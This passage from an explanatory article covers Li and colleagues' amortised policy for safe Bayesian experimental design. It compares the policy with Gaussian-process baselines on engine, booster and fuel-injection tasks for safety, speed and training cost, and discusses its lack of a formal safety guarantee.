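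In Li's comparison, training ALINE for five inputs and 40 queries also took about 350 hours, while training Li's unconstrained policy took about two. Huang and colleagues list further limits of their method, which Li's policy shares: each network works for one prior and one number of inputs, and its performance can drop when real data differ from the training data.

### Results with a safety constraint

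The experiments compared the safe version with seven baselines, all with α = 0.05. Six used the constrained entropy rule with different models: an ordinary GP, an amortised GP, a sparse GP, a mixture of 30 GPs and two pretrained transformers that predict f and q directly. The seventh picked at random from the inputs that a GP certified as safe.

The experiments covered five tasks, each repeated five times. Two used artificial functions of two inputs, the Simionescu and Townsend functions. The third used the booster data and limited an aerodynamic coefficient that matters for stability, though this is not strictly a safety limit. The fourth was to learn an engine's roughness from three inputs while keeping the exhaust temperature down. The fifth used the fuel-injection system, which has seven inputs and a maximum pressure.

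On every task, more than 95% of the policy's queries were safe. Its models were about as accurate as those of the ordinary and amortised GP loops on three tasks, and slightly less accurate on the Townsend function and the injection system. The policy beat safe random selection on all five tasks. The two transformers did well on the booster and engine data, but on the artificial functions either their models were poor or their queries were unsafe.

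The policy was between 10 and 600 times faster than the baselines. On the injection system it took less than 0.1 seconds per query, while the amortised GP, usually the fastest of the GP methods, took about 8.4 seconds. A system that requires a new query every second could therefore use the policy but not this baseline.

Some of that gap comes from how Li's group set up the search. Before each query, the GP methods scored every trajectory in a pool of a million. On the artificial functions, they searched only 5,000 candidates. A pool that small would have cut most of the 8.4 seconds but made the search less thorough. The policy output a point in continuous space, which the program replaced with the nearest trajectory in the pool.

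The injection system was also the task for which the policy was least general. Li and colleagues chose the training lengthscales to suit it, with ranges that varied by input from 0.15–0.45 to 1.7–5.1, whereas the GP baselines had to estimate the lengthscales from the readings. The experiment also made every trajectory in the pool available at any time, but on a real test bench the engine has to travel safely from the end of one trajectory to the start of the next.

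### When the training pays off

Training took between 2.5 and 12 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Li's group calculated how many times one must use a policy before the time saved over the ordinary GP loop exceeds the training time. They counted five repetitions as one use, so the table multiplies their figures by five to give the number of single runs.

| Inputs | Initial readings | Queries per run | Training time | Runs to break even |
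|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 2.5 hours | 60–75 |
| 3 | 5 | 60 | 4 hours | 50 |
| 7 | 10 | 100 | 12 hours | 45 |

Training the policy is not worthwhile for a single run on one test bench, because with seven inputs it would take 12 hours and save about 16 minutes of waiting. A manufacturer who calibrates hundreds of similar engines would save time overall. Li and colleagues add that the comparison does not matter if the system cannot wait, because then the slower method cannot run at all. They also trained from a few different random starts and kept the network with the best score, so the total training time is probably a few times longer.

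A pretrained policy can be reused only where its training assumptions hold. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of amortised policies. Their network accepts extra information during deployment, such as an expert's beliefs about a parameter or data from earlier experiments. A filter compares this information with the new readings and discards whatever looks inconsistent. On four benchmarks, reliable information sped up early learning, and misleading information did little harm. A similar method might let an engineer give a safe policy information about where the safe region lies, but Zhao and colleagues did not include safety constraints. Their filter also needs at least one reading from the new system before it passes on any outside information.

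### Speed without a guarantee

The policy has no formal safety guarantee. Li and colleagues argue that the guarantees of other methods typically assume well-chosen GP hyperparameters, which are rarely available in real applications. The evidence on wrong lengthscales and norm bounds supports this argument, as do the results on engine data, where GP methods fell short of their nominal safety.

But the same objection applies to the policy, whose training also assumes a range of hyperparameters. Even when a guarantee's premises are doubtful, an engineer can use it to see what to make more cautious. In a GP loop, the engineer can shorten the lengthscale, widen the margin or switch to a slope limit, and can predict how each change will affect the safe set. The engineer has no such control over a trained policy. The policy also returns an input without a probability that the input is safe, so nobody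 can see whether a query was only marginally safe.

The experiments include too few queries to replace a proof. With five repetitions of 30 queries, a safe share just above 95% would allow seven violations in 150 queries. On the injection system, it would allow 24 in 500. That rate may be acceptable on a rig with an automatic pressure cut-off, but not where one failure destroys the equipment.

An engineer could recover some of the lost protection by checking each proposal with a GP before measuring, as with the imperfect searches described earlier. With 100 readings and a fixed kernel, each check takes about a millionth of a second, and the policy would still replace the search, so most of the speed would remain. The check would be only as reliable as the GP's kernel. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.
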